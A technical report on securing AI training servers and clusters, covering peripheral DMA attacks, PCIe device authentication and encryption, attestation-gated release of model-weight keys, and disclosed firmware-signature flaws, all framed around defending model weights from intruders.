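One of the Linux attacks worked because the IOMMU grants access to memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, while a network buffer may need only 2,048. The kernel could use the rest of the page for something else, and the fake card could read that too. The card also delayed reporting that it had finished with a buffer, so Linux kept the page open and the card read new data as the kernel reused other parts of the page. Some of that data was unencrypted traffic from a virtual private network.

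The full bypass on Linux used Address Translation Services (ATS), which let a device translate memory addresses itself and mark its requests as already translated. The fake card advertised support for ATS and Linux accepted this, so the card could reach all of memory by marking its requests as translated. Only two of the test machines supported ATS, and one of them was a server.

*Struck by a Thunderbolt* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019), which summarizes its authors' own research, argues that developers must harden the interface between peripherals and the IOMMU as they have hardened the one between programs and the kernel. The fixes of 2018 and 2019 did only part of this and mostly concerned Thunderbolt on laptops. An AI server's cards sit in internal slots, so its operator should check that the IOMMU covers them too. ATS should stay off except for authenticated devices that need it.

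### Blocked ports and declared identities

The simplest defence is to block external ports, such as USB, with locking plugs or disable them in the system BIOS. Someone with enough time can remove a plug, and someone with control of the BIOS can turn a port back on. Blocking external ports also doesn't protect the slots inside the case.

An intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can type on the server without touching a USB port, so USB controls don't keep out every fake keyboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur compare the BMC's remote access to plugging in a monitor and keyboard.

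If some ports must stay open, the operating system can limit which devices it uses. Linux, for example, can leave a new USB device inactive until a rule allows it. A rule can match the device's class, such as storage or keyboard, or its vendor, product and serial numbers.

Rules based on device class work fairly well because the operating system treats a device as the class it reports. If a rule admits storage but not keyboards, a malicious USB stick that reports itself as storage cannot send keystrokes. Rules based on vendor and product numbers are much weaker. A network card, for example, supplies both numbers from its own memory, so an attacker can program another board to send the same ones. A serial number is just as easy to copy once the attacker has read it from a genuine device.

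macOS refused to load drivers for Thunderbolt devices that were not on Apple's list. Markettos and colleagues bypassed this check by changing their fake card's ID numbers to match those of a network card from an old Mac Pro. An attacker can also choose the ID numbers of a device whose driver has a known flaw, and the operating system will load that driver.

An approved device can also contain an unapproved component. Thunderbolt's own access control checks the outer device, such as a docking station, but not the PCIe card inside. When researchers replaced the card in an approved dock, a Mac accepted the new one without a prompt.

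### Confining a device to its own memory

The IOMMU limits which memory a device can reach, even if the device reports a false identity. If each device has its own table, a card without a driver can't reach any memory, because the operating system has not granted it any. An operator can therefore keep a newly installed card from reaching memory by withholding its driver until the card has passed its checks.

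A card may be able to get around this protection by using DMA during start-up, before the operating system has set up the IOMMU, so the firmware has to enable the IOMMU first. The IOMMU also selects a table by the source address in each PCIe request, and a malicious card can forge another card's address.

Strict use of the IOMMU is also slow. A network card running at 40 gigabits per second can handle up to 60 million packets per second, and the operating system may have to grant and withdraw memory access for each one. Markettos and colleagues cite a measurement in which waiting for every withdrawal to take effect reduced throughput by up to 80% on demanding workloads. The problem is worse for GPUs, because they use many small areas spread across memory. Operating systems therefore often delay withdrawals or leave some memory permanently open.

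The IOMMU also can't protect data that a device is supposed to handle. A malicious network card can copy every packet it sends without reading any forbidden memory. The server has to encrypt its traffic before the card receives it.

### Authenticating the card and encrypting its link

A card that supports SPDM can prove its identity and sign measurements of its firmware, which an impostor with copied vendor and product numbers can't do.

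Authentication doesn't replace the IOMMU, because an attacker can still take over a genuine card by exploiting its approved firmware. Markettos and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which researchers took over a phone's Wi-Fi chip by radio and then used it to attack the phone's main memory.

Authentication alone also does not protect later traffic from an interposer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), part of the PCIe standard, encrypts this traffic and lets the receiver detect changes.

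The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) goes a step further and admits a device into a trusted execution environment (TEE). Williams, in *PCI/TSM*, explains that it builds on device authentication and IDE and lets a device access the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. A trusted component of the processor platform, the TEE security manager, coordinates the process:

1. The security manager authenticates the device over SPDM and collects its certificates and measurements.
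2. The security manager and the device set up IDE keys at both ends of the link, and encrypted traffic can begin.
3. The host assigns the device to a confidential virtual machine, and the device locks its configuration.
4. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, its measurements and a report of the locked configuration against its own policy.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the device starts work with direct access to private memory. If someone later changes a locked setting, the device stops and loses this access.

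SPDM shows which device is present and what firmware it reports. IDE shows that the traffic comes from the holder of the session keys and that nobody has changed it in transit. TDISP lets a virtual machine check that its assigned device has the configuration the virtual machine approved.

The security manager, rather than the host's operating system, sets up the IDE keys because a confidential virtual machine does not trust the host. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) explains that this lets the security manager later certify the device at the virtual machine's request. The security manager is firmware in a separate coprocessor on AMD processors, and software in a protected mode of the main processor on Intel and Arm.

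TDISP also makes accepting a bad device more dangerous. It removes the shared buffers, called bounce buffers, through which a confidential virtual machine and an H100 exchange data. This speeds up transfers by avoiding copying, but it gives the GPU access to memory that was previously closed to it. The virtual machine's check in step 4 therefore matters more.

### Which hardware and Linux versions support this

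IDE and TDISP need support from the processor, the device, the firmware and the operating system. Any PCIe switch between the processor and a GPU must also pass encrypted traffic through.

| Part | Support | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9005 processors | Linux 6.19 added link encryption through AMD's SEV-TIO | Admission into a virtual machine through TDISP in that Linux release |
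| Intel Xeon 6 processors with P-cores | Hardware support for TDX Connect | Linux support, still under review in July 2026 |
| Arm processors with CCA | A Linux implementation in development | Inclusion in Linux 6.19 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell B100 and B200 GPUs | IDE and TDISP | A compatible processor, firmware and driver in each server |
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Encrypted bounce buffers | IDE and TDISP |

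Linux 6.19 adds PCIe link encryption, which Williams describes as the first phase, with the complete TDISP process to follow. This phase authenticates devices by certificate and may stop an interposer from reading PCIe traffic. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) overstates what the release offers by claiming that it lets PCIe devices encrypt their communication with confidential virtual machines.

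When Intel announced TDX Connect, it said customers would also need suitable devices and host software. Xu (2026) proposed the Linux code in March 2026, in *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*. The proposal covered only link encryption (IDE), and Xu aimed to get it into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". Developers including Tng (2026) were still discussing it on 4 July. Operators with Intel processors should check their kernel's release notes before relying on IDE.

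### The IDE flaws of December 2025

In December 2025, researchers at Intel and the body that maintains the PCIe standard, PCI-SIG, disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification. The encryption itself is sound, but the rules about order, timing and clean-up left gaps. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describe them:

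- **Reordering (CVE-2025-9612).** An attacker can change the order of some encrypted packets without detection. If a device writes new data and then a "ready" signal, the receiver might get the signal first and use the old data.
- **Late replies (CVE-2025-9613).** Each request has a tag that matches it with its reply. If a request times out and another one reuses its tag, a late reply to the first can pass as the reply to the second. Data could then go to the wrong virtual machine.
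- **Leftover writes (CVE-2025-9614).** When a device moves from one virtual machine to another, a delayed write from the first session may take effect in the second.

Intel and AMD both rate each flaw a low 1.8 out of 10, partly because exploiting it takes a complex attack and high privileges on the server. But confidential computing is supposed to protect a customer from a host that already has those privileges, so the rating may understate the risk for a customer who distrusts the cloud operator.

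PCI-SIG has drafted a change to versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and makers of older 5.x systems can apply it too. Intel (2025) lists some Xeon 6 processors as affected and gives guidance on each flaw. To address leftover writes, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected to arrive with version 2.1 of its TDX software. AMD says its EPYC 9005 processors may be affected, but its notice lists no fix.

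The CERT Coordination Center lists two of 25 organisations, AMD and Intel, as affected. It lists NVIDIA, Dell and two others as unaffected, and the status of the other 19, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as unknown. The operating system may not notice an attack, because IDE works below it. A verifier can help by refusing processor or device firmware that lacks the fix, if the maker gives the fixed firmware a new version number.

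### One accelerator server

Suppose a server contains eight Blackwell GPUs, two ConnectX-8 network cards, several drives and a BMC, and a technician arrives with a service laptop.

| Part | Authenticated or only listed | What limits the damage if it is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Authenticated by a signed report | The IOMMU and the virtual machine's memory protection |
| Network cards | Authenticated over SPDM | The IOMMU; encryption before data reaches the card |
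| Drives | Usually only listed, by model, serial number and firmware version | The IOMMU; encryption before data reaches the drive |
| BMC | Authenticated if it has a root of trust that can sign; otherwise listed | A separate management network; limits on what it can reach |
| Service laptop | Authenticated if the operator has given it a certificate; otherwise listed | Access to one server, for one job |

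Network cards are relatively well covered. NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation on the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, as well as on its NVLink 6 switch chip. Operators still have to request the attestation reports. A server that loads the driver based on the product number alone gets no benefit from the card's certificate.

The operator should ask each drive maker for a certificate chain and reference values. Without them, the inventory contains only the information a drive reports about itself, which a malicious replacement can copy. If the server encrypts data before writing it, a malicious drive can't read the data but can still lose it or return an old copy.

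The BMC needs a check of its own. GPUs in confidential mode restrict what it can see, but other parts of the server may not. (Flaws in BMC firmware belong to a later section.)

A technician's laptop usually connects through the management network rather than PCIe. If the network recognises the laptop by its hardware address, another laptop can copy that address, just as a USB device can copy the product numbers that a USB rule checks. The operator can instead store a private key in the laptop's trusted platform module (TPM) and admit only a machine that can sign with it. Malware on the genuine laptop could still send commands under the technician's name, so the operator should restrict the laptop's access to the server that needs repair.

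### Cables, optical modules and power units

Plain copper cables and most of the optical modules that convert network signals into light can't be authenticated because they have no key. An optical module usually stores its maker's name, part number and serial number, but anyone who can program a module's memory can copy them.

An operator can avoid having to trust parts that only carry data by having the devices at each end encrypt it. IDE does this for PCIe connections, and Blackwell GPUs do it for NVLink. Network cards or separate encryption devices can do it for the links between servers. A malicious cable or optical module can then capture only encrypted data, though it can still cut the connection and detect when data moves and roughly how much.

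Thiergart and colleagues add further protection for the most sensitive networks. For connections between sites, they require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. For short connections, they also require protected cable routes, which make the cable harder to reach.

Encryption does little to protect against a malicious power unit, because the unit doesn't carry the server's data. It could switch the server off, or record changes in power use that reveal something about the workload. If it has a management connection, it could also try to exploit a flaw in the BMC. Thiergart and colleagues' measures against leaking signals include power conditioning, which makes it harder to pick up information from the power line outside the protected area.

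Otherwise the operator has to rely on inspection. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection and tests for counterfeits and tampering. Staff can compare a new power unit or cable with a sample they trust, check its serial number against the purchase record, and open or X-ray a few from each delivery. They may still miss a small implant inside a sealed connector, and an inspection on arrival can't detect a part that someone swaps later.

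## How are the checks enforced across a training cluster?

An attestation report does not block anything by itself, so a failed check has an effect only if another system withholds something the server needs. On an H100, for example, a badly written start-up script could switch the GPU to its ready state without waiting for the verifier's result.

### Where a failed check can stop a server

An operator can act on a failed check at four points.

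| Point | What the server can't do after a failed check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boot | Start unapproved firmware or an unapproved operating system | Changes after the server has started |
| Network admission | Reach storage and other servers | Misuse of connections the network allows |
| Job scheduling | Receive work from the scheduler | An intruder can bypass or alter the scheduler |
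| Key release | Decrypt the model weights | Theft of weights the server has already decrypted |

To control which servers can join the network, the operator can give each healthy server a short-lived certificate and configure the others to refuse connections from any server without one. Spina and colleagues suggest doing this with SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software services. A server that fails a check gets no new certificate, and its old one should expire within two to three check intervals.

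Job scheduling is the weakest of the four points, because the scheduler is ordinary software that an intruder with administrator rights can change. Spina and colleagues consider the case in which someone moves a job to a server that has not passed attestation. Their defence is to withhold the decryption key from the new server, which can't produce a valid report and so has only encrypted files.

### One key release, step by step

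NVIDIA publishes reference requirements for releasing a model's key to a confidential virtual machine. A release that meets them could run as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key-management service. The weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the virtual machine.
2. The host starts a measured virtual machine, with the processor and GPU in confidential mode.
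3. The verifier sends a nonce. The virtual machine returns fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU, its own image, its launch configuration and the firmware.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and policy. If anything fails to match, the key service keeps the key. Engineers call this failing closed.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the virtual machine without exposing it to storage that the host can read.
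6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.
7. The operator logs the check and the release, but not the key, the weights or any customer data.

Step 5 needs a safeguard against relay attacks, because the key could otherwise go to a different computer than the one that passed. Spina and colleagues require the report to include a commitment to the connection's public key, such as its hash. The key service can then confirm that the attested machine is at the other end of the connection. It cannot confirm this if a load balancer decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, because the service then receives the load balancer's public key.

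Spina and colleagues rely on authenticated encryption to detect any change to the model weights during decryption. They do not hash the weights in step 3 because model files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and they consider hashing them at boot too slow.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also describes a design that sends the key directly to the accelerator. The host needs no TEE, so there is less to attest than on an H100, but the accelerator must be able to pass the key service's checks by itself.

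An operator who revokes a workload's keys also has to stop the virtual machine or cut its network connections, because weights already in GPU memory remain usable. Spina and colleagues write that a workload becomes effectively inert once the operator revokes its keys, which is true of a job that has to request a key for each new batch of data.

### Showing that the parts belong together

A server has separate reports for its processor and each GPU, and a verifier that judges them one by one can be fooled. Suppose an attacker controls two servers:

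| | Virtual machine | GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | Approved | Old, with a known flaw |
| Server B | Altered | Approved |

An attacker might have two servers: A runs an approved virtual machine but has a flawed GPU, and B has an approved GPU but runs an unapproved virtual machine. Neither should receive the key that decrypts the model weights. If the verifier accepts the reports as separate messages, the attacker can combine A's virtual machine report with B's GPU report. Both are genuine and pass, so the key service sends the key to A, which loads the weights onto the flawed GPU.

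Composite attestation is meant to prevent this by checking the reports together. In Spina and colleagues' design, the verifier derives the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's nonce, such as the verifier's challenge and the hash of the connection's public key. A GPU report made for another session then contains the wrong nonce.

Matching reports from a CPU and a GPU do not prove that the two are in the same server. A GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, so an attacker could pass server A's nonce to the GPU in server B and get a matching report. The verifier relies on the software in the virtual machine to link the two. The software's driver has an encrypted session with one GPU, and approved software should submit only that GPU's report. The verifier therefore has to check the virtual machine's image as strictly as it checks the GPU.

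Intel's Trust Authority service offers composite attestation (Intel, 2026). It checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA and returns one signed token with both results. Intel's documentation says the GPU can be local or remote, so the token doesn't prove that the processor and GPUs are in the same machine.

One request to Trust Authority can cover up to eight GPUs. The returned token contains an overall result and details for each GPU. Spina and colleagues treat one failed GPU as a failure of the whole machine, and they require the published results to include the total number of GPUs. Without an expected total, a server with eight GPUs could leave out a failing GPU and pass with the other seven.

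The switches that connect the GPUs need their own check because Intel's combined token has sections only for the processor and the GPUs. The operator has to collect the switches' reports separately and compare them with its record of how the machine is wired.

The checks are harder to enforce in a rack-scale system because many servers share one set of switches. A rack with 72 GPUs would need at least nine requests to Intel's service. Spina and colleagues' verdict also covers only one machine. The operator therefore has to keep a list of the processors, GPUs and switches in each rack, and hold back the job until every part on the list has passed.

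The servers also have to authenticate one another during the job. Otherwise an approved server could send its data to any machine that answers at the expected address.

### Changes after the check

An intruder can take over a server a minute after it passes an attestation check. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and it exists on GPUs as well as host processors.

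Existing GPU checks verify a program only when it loads, according to *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have redirected a running GPU program by overflowing its memory, which leaves the hash of the loaded file unchanged. An attacker who controls the host application can also launch the wrong approved GPU program. WarpGuard detects both attacks by recording each GPU program's execution path and which part of the host application launched it. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested it on a small computer for robots. WarpGuard assumes the operating system and driver are trustworthy, so it would not protect a customer from a hostile cloud host.

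For servers, the draft framework that Spina and colleagues published through MITRE in May 2026 replaces the single check with continuous ones. It divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What the verifier examines | When | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Identity and firmware of the processor and GPUs | Mainly at boot | Pass or fail |
| Image | Operating system, containers and model files | At boot and when containers start or change | Pass or fail |
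| Runtime | Kernel memory, new processes and outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

When a machine fails a check in any active layer, the operator's systems withdraw its keys and credentials. An alert only notifies the operator and leaves the machine's access in place, so a team can learn what a normal training job looks like before it starts blocking anything.

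The comparison takes place inside the TEE or next to it, and only a signed verdict leaves. This protects privacy and reduces the amount of data sent, since a thorough kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory. Each verdict has a higher number than the last, so an attacker can't replay an old pass. If a machine sends nothing for two intervals, the framework counts this as a failure. The operator can also demand an immediate check, for example after a warning about a new attack.

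Runtime checks have large gaps. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder can hide data in permitted connections, and that some ways of redirecting the kernel escape the basic checks. Python code loaded during a job may also escape measurement, which matters because researchers write much of their training code in Python. Their framework can check little inside the GPU, where the available monitoring data varies by maker and has no standard.

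### How often to check

The right interval depends on how much damage an intruder can do between two checks. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the server has a 10-gigabit-per-second connection to the outside:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the operator checks once an hour and the intruder starts just after a check, stealing the weights takes about 13 minutes and ends more than 46 minutes before the next check. If the intruder starts at a random time, the chance that a check happens during the theft is about 22%.

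If each server is checked every 60 seconds, at most 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of the weights, can leave between checks. The operator has to act as soon as a server fails a check. If the operator instead waits for the server's certificate to expire, and the certificate has three minutes left, another 225 gigabytes could leave.

These figures assume that the check can detect the intruder at all. A program that copies weights over a permitted connection could pass the check every minute until it finished. Limiting outgoing traffic helps whether or not the check can detect the intruder. At 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 22 hours, so even hourly checks would have many chances to catch it. Spina and colleagues also propose a filter inside the virtual machine that immediately blocks connections to unlisted addresses.

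### What attestation costs

Checking a server takes seconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 checks of an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU. The verifier ran on the same host, so the average excludes network delays.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports longer attestation times for a system with an AMD TEE and an NVIDIA GPU: 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent software. Reusing saved reports can reduce these times, but an old report can't reveal a recent change.

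A few seconds of checks at the start hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks, but repeated checks could matter more. Spina and colleagues leave each operator to work out how well frequent reports from every GPU would scale. A verifier that checked 2,048 servers every minute would have to handle about 34 servers per second.

### What encryption costs

Most of the slowdown in confidential computing comes from encrypting data as it moves between CPUs and GPUs. An operator can avoid this slowdown by attesting its servers without using confidential mode, but it then gives up that mode's protection.

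Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential mode by running each job with and without it on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. In confidential mode, training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers took 13% longer per step, and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. With 8-bit numbers, the first model took 24% longer.

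Encrypting the NVLink traffic between GPUs caused the delay, while the GPUs calculated as fast as before. Small transfers took about four times as long. For the all-reduce operation, which combines results from every GPU, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss of bandwidth, but their measurements show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is about 16%.

The slowdown was smaller when running a finished model. With careful tuning, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. A smaller model on one GPU with unmodified software lost 34% to 39%, mostly because the GPU had to wait for the host. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that response times on an older GPU rose by 21% for one model and 27% for another.

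*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. On four GPUs, each training step took an average of 8.68 times as long as it did without a trusted execution environment (TEE). For GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, it took 41.6 times as long.

Their explanation is useful even if the figures are out of date. In their set-up, each GPU trains a copy of the model on different data, and the GPUs then combine their gradients, the adjustments that training calculates. They pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and have to encrypt and decrypt each piece on the way. For n GPUs and k rounds of combining per training step, each GPU performs:

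4 × k × (n − 1) encryption or decryption operations

With four GPUs, each round takes 12 operations, so ResNet-50, a small image model, needs 60 operations over 5 rounds, and GPT-2-XL needs 1,704 over 142 rounds. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of rounds by sending larger pieces, which cut GPT-2-XL's slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

NVIDIA had not released a driver for this kind of training, so the encryption between GPUs had to be emulated in software. The emulation was tested against a real H100, but with only one GPU, so the test could not confirm the overhead of encrypted traffic between GPUs. Blackwell's built-in NVLink encryption is evidently much faster.

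| Measurement | Hardware | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Training, 16-bit | 11–13% longer per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Training, 8-bit | 24% longer per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200 GPUs | Running a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | About 1.5% or 3% less throughput |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | Training six models, default settings | 8.68 times as long on average |
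| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | Training GPT-2-XL, larger pieces | 3.03 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their figures are the better guide for a single Blackwell server. Further tests are needed before applying the 13% figure to a whole cluster, because they did not measure traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through both host processors. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on those processors to become the main bottleneck.

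*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes a similar detour inside H100 servers, where GPUs that need a protected connection have to communicate through the host because their NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

### When the verifier is down

Verification can fail even when every server is healthy. Intel's service returns no token for a combined check if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel recommends automatic retries. It also offers a local verifier for the GPU reports, but this verifier still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

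NVIDIA's requirement to fail closed is easy to accept before a job starts, when refusing a key only delays the job. It is much more disruptive during a run, because a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each loses 16,384 GPU-hours for every hour it is stopped. Under the two-interval rule that Spina and colleagues propose, every affected server would lose its trusted status after two minutes without contact.

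Stopping the servers as soon as the verifier fails also makes sabotage easy, because an attacker can halt the run by knocking out the verifier. But if the servers continue, an attacker who knocks out the verifier can then steal the weights unobserved.

The operator can treat a missing answer differently from a bad one:

| Event | New servers and keys | Servers already in the run |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is down | Refuse | Continue for a fixed time, with connections to the outside closed |
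| One server stops reporting | Refuse for that server | Isolate it and pause the run |
| One server fails a check | Refuse for that server | Isolate it and return to an earlier checkpoint |

Training mostly needs traffic within the cluster, so outside connections can usually be closed, which makes the first of these policies much safer. If some must stay open, the fixed time should be shorter than the time needed to copy the weights out, which is 13 minutes in the earlier example. The policy still leaves the run open to sabotage from inside the cluster until the verifier is available again.

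### How a replacement server joins

Large training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state, so that they can resume after a fault. If a server breaks, the operator can resume from the latest checkpoint. But if a server fails attestation, an intruder may have been using it to send bad gradients to every other server since its last successful check, so it is safer to resume from a checkpoint saved before that check. More frequent checks therefore reduce how much training the operator has to repeat.

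Spina and colleagues recommend redeploying a failed machine from scratch rather than repairing it while it runs. A reboot starts a new attestation session, and neither the rebooted machine nor its replacement inherits access from the old session. They want automatic recovery for large fleets, with the need for human approval depending on how serious the failure is.

A replacement could join as follows:

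1. The operator keeps spare servers switched on, with approved firmware but no model keys.
2. When a server fails, the operator cancels its certificate and replaces any keys it shared with the others.
3. The verifier checks a spare with a new nonce, because the spare may have changed since its last check.
4. The spare receives its own certificate, and the other servers accept its connections.
5. The key service releases the key to the checkpoint, and the run resumes.

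Checking the spares in advance makes it less likely that step 3 will fail while the rest of the cluster waits. Loading the checkpoint may take longer than the check. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second from the host to a B200 in confidential mode, so filling the GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory would take about 18 seconds.

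## How have firmware checks failed without physical access?

A verifier can apply its policy correctly and still admit a compromised server, because it relies on checks that the server's own chips and firmware carry out. Unlike the SPDM and PCIe flaws described earlier, which were errors in published standards, the flaws in this section were mostly in firmware and chips. Attackers could exploit them without opening the case. Most required administrator rights on the server, which a cloud operator always has.

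### A signature that covered the wrong code

Before the BMC in a Supermicro server installs new firmware, it hashes the signed parts of the uploaded file and checks the manufacturer's signature against the result. It finds the signed parts by reading a table in the same file. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that an attacker could edit this table. The genuine code was still in the file, so the hash matched, but the BMC installed and ran the attacker's code.

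NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. Binarly, the firmware security company where Ivanov works, bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both problems, and Binarly bypassed both fixes. Supermicro released more patches in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code and concluded that it closes the gap.

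An attacker needed administrator access to the baseboard management controller (BMC) or, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns, had to trick an administrator into installing the malicious firmware. Either route gave the attacker lasting control of the BMC and access to the server's main operating system. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record for one of the flaws, rates the technical impact as "total" but lists no exploitation.

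Attestation would have revealed the altered firmware only if the root of trust had measured the part that was changed. One of the affected boards had a root-of-trust feature, but it checked only the bootloader at start-up. Binarly changed the operating system kernel, which loads later, and the BMC ran the altered kernel. A verifier that received only the bootloader's hash would have accepted this BMC. A separate security chip that measured the whole firmware image would probably have reported an unexpected hash.

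Two weaknesses remained after the January 2026 patches. Supermicro still used the same signing keys, so the flawed releases still have valid signatures, and the new firmware rejects them only because their files are laid out differently. On one board, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one ran in a protected environment, so an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to skip the new check.

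### A signature with a weak hash

Microcode is code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD processors check for AMD's signature before accepting a microcode patch. In 2024, Google researchers found a flaw in this check, which they called EntrySign.

The signature covers a hash of the patch, which AMD computed with CMAC, a function meant for authenticating messages between parties that share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different message with the same output. Every processor needs the key to check patches, so an attacker only has to extract it from one processor.

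*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers, who recognised the key in an old Zen 1 processor as an example printed in a NIST publication and found that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could write their own microcode patches and make processors accept them as AMD's.

To load malicious microcode, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. AMD rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and says that malicious microcode could expose or alter the data of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. According to Google's advisory, quoted in Security Affairs' *AMD fixed a flaw that allowed to load malicious microcode*, the flaw could also undermine dynamic root of trust measurement, which starts a new chain of measurements on a running machine.

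An SEV-SNP attestation report would probably not have revealed the malicious microcode. It gives the microcode's version number but no hash, so an altered patch with an ordinary version number would look normal.

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the secure processor, a small separate processor that handles security tasks, so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a patch. A verifier can require the repaired version through the attestation report. The minimum SEV-SNP firmware value is 24 for the EPYC 7003 series, known as Milan, and 23 for the EPYC 9004 series, known as Genoa. (AMD writes these as 0x18 and 0x17.)

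The fix reached customers slowly because server makers had to include it in a BIOS update. Google made the flaw public in February 2025, 131 days after reporting it to AMD. An operating system update alone cannot complete the repair, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). A server with the old BIOS cannot load the newer microcode, and updated Linux kernels give it the last compatible release, from October 2025. An operator that skips the BIOS update therefore also misses later microcode fixes.

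### A forged version number

Requiring a minimum firmware version works only if a machine with old firmware cannot pass as one with new firmware. AMD's first SEV processors did not prevent this. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes how researchers extracted the private attestation keys from three EPYC processors. The keys were permanent, so a firmware update could not invalidate a stolen key.

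For SEV-SNP, AMD tied the signing key to the firmware version. The processor starts from a secret root seed in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly. For one layer of firmware with version number v, between 0 and 255:

seed for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The processor hashes the root seed 231 times for version 24 and 232 times for version 23. Firmware at version 24 can hash its own seed once more to get the seed for version 23. Firmware at version 23 can't get the version 24 seed, because nobody can reverse the hash. A server with old firmware therefore can't sign as version 24 unless someone obtains the root seed.

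Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from an AMD Milan processor using only software. They first exploited a flaw in the secure processor's permanent start-up code to run their own code. AMD had acknowledged this flaw in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the seed against reading but not writing, and used this to recover the seed. They call this second step BadFuse.

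The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the chip that stores the BIOS, for example through the BMC. With the processor's root seed, the attacker can sign a report that claims any firmware version. The verifier cannot detect the forgery because the signature and certificate chain are valid, so requiring the minimum firmware version for EntrySign gives no protection on that processor.

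AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD designed the versioned keys for exactly this situation, in which an attacker controls old firmware and wants it to pass as up to date. AMD also cannot remove the flawed start-up code from existing chips.

### Stolen signing certificates

An attacker who has the manufacturer's signing key can pass a signature check even if the check has no flaws. In 2022, attackers stole two code-signing certificates and their private keys from NVIDIA and published them. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software.

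The stolen certificates were for signing Windows programs and drivers. An attacker could not use them to sign GPU firmware, which a GPU checks against different keys, or an attestation report, which requires a key from inside the GPU. Most training clusters run Linux, which does not use these certificates to approve drivers, so the theft mainly endangered Windows machines.

A GPU doesn't measure its driver, so only host attestation could have revealed a malicious one, and only if the verifier compared exact hashes. An allowlist rule that accepted any NVIDIA-signed driver would have let it through. Windows accepted the certificates even after they expired, so administrators had to block them explicitly.

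### Firmware that nobody checked

Some devices run firmware without checking it. Arm's Mali GPUs contain a small controller that schedules work and manages access to memory. The operating system loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary file. MOLE, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces that file with malicious firmware.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that an attacker who controls the operating system kernel could use MOLE to copy protected data at over 40 megabytes per second and change AI models' results. Attestation of the main processor would not reveal the attack if nothing measured the controller's firmware.

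Mali GPUs are mostly found in phones and other small devices and are not data-centre accelerators. Hasan writes that the problem also affects cloud accelerators but does not test any. For comparison, an H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on its control firmware.

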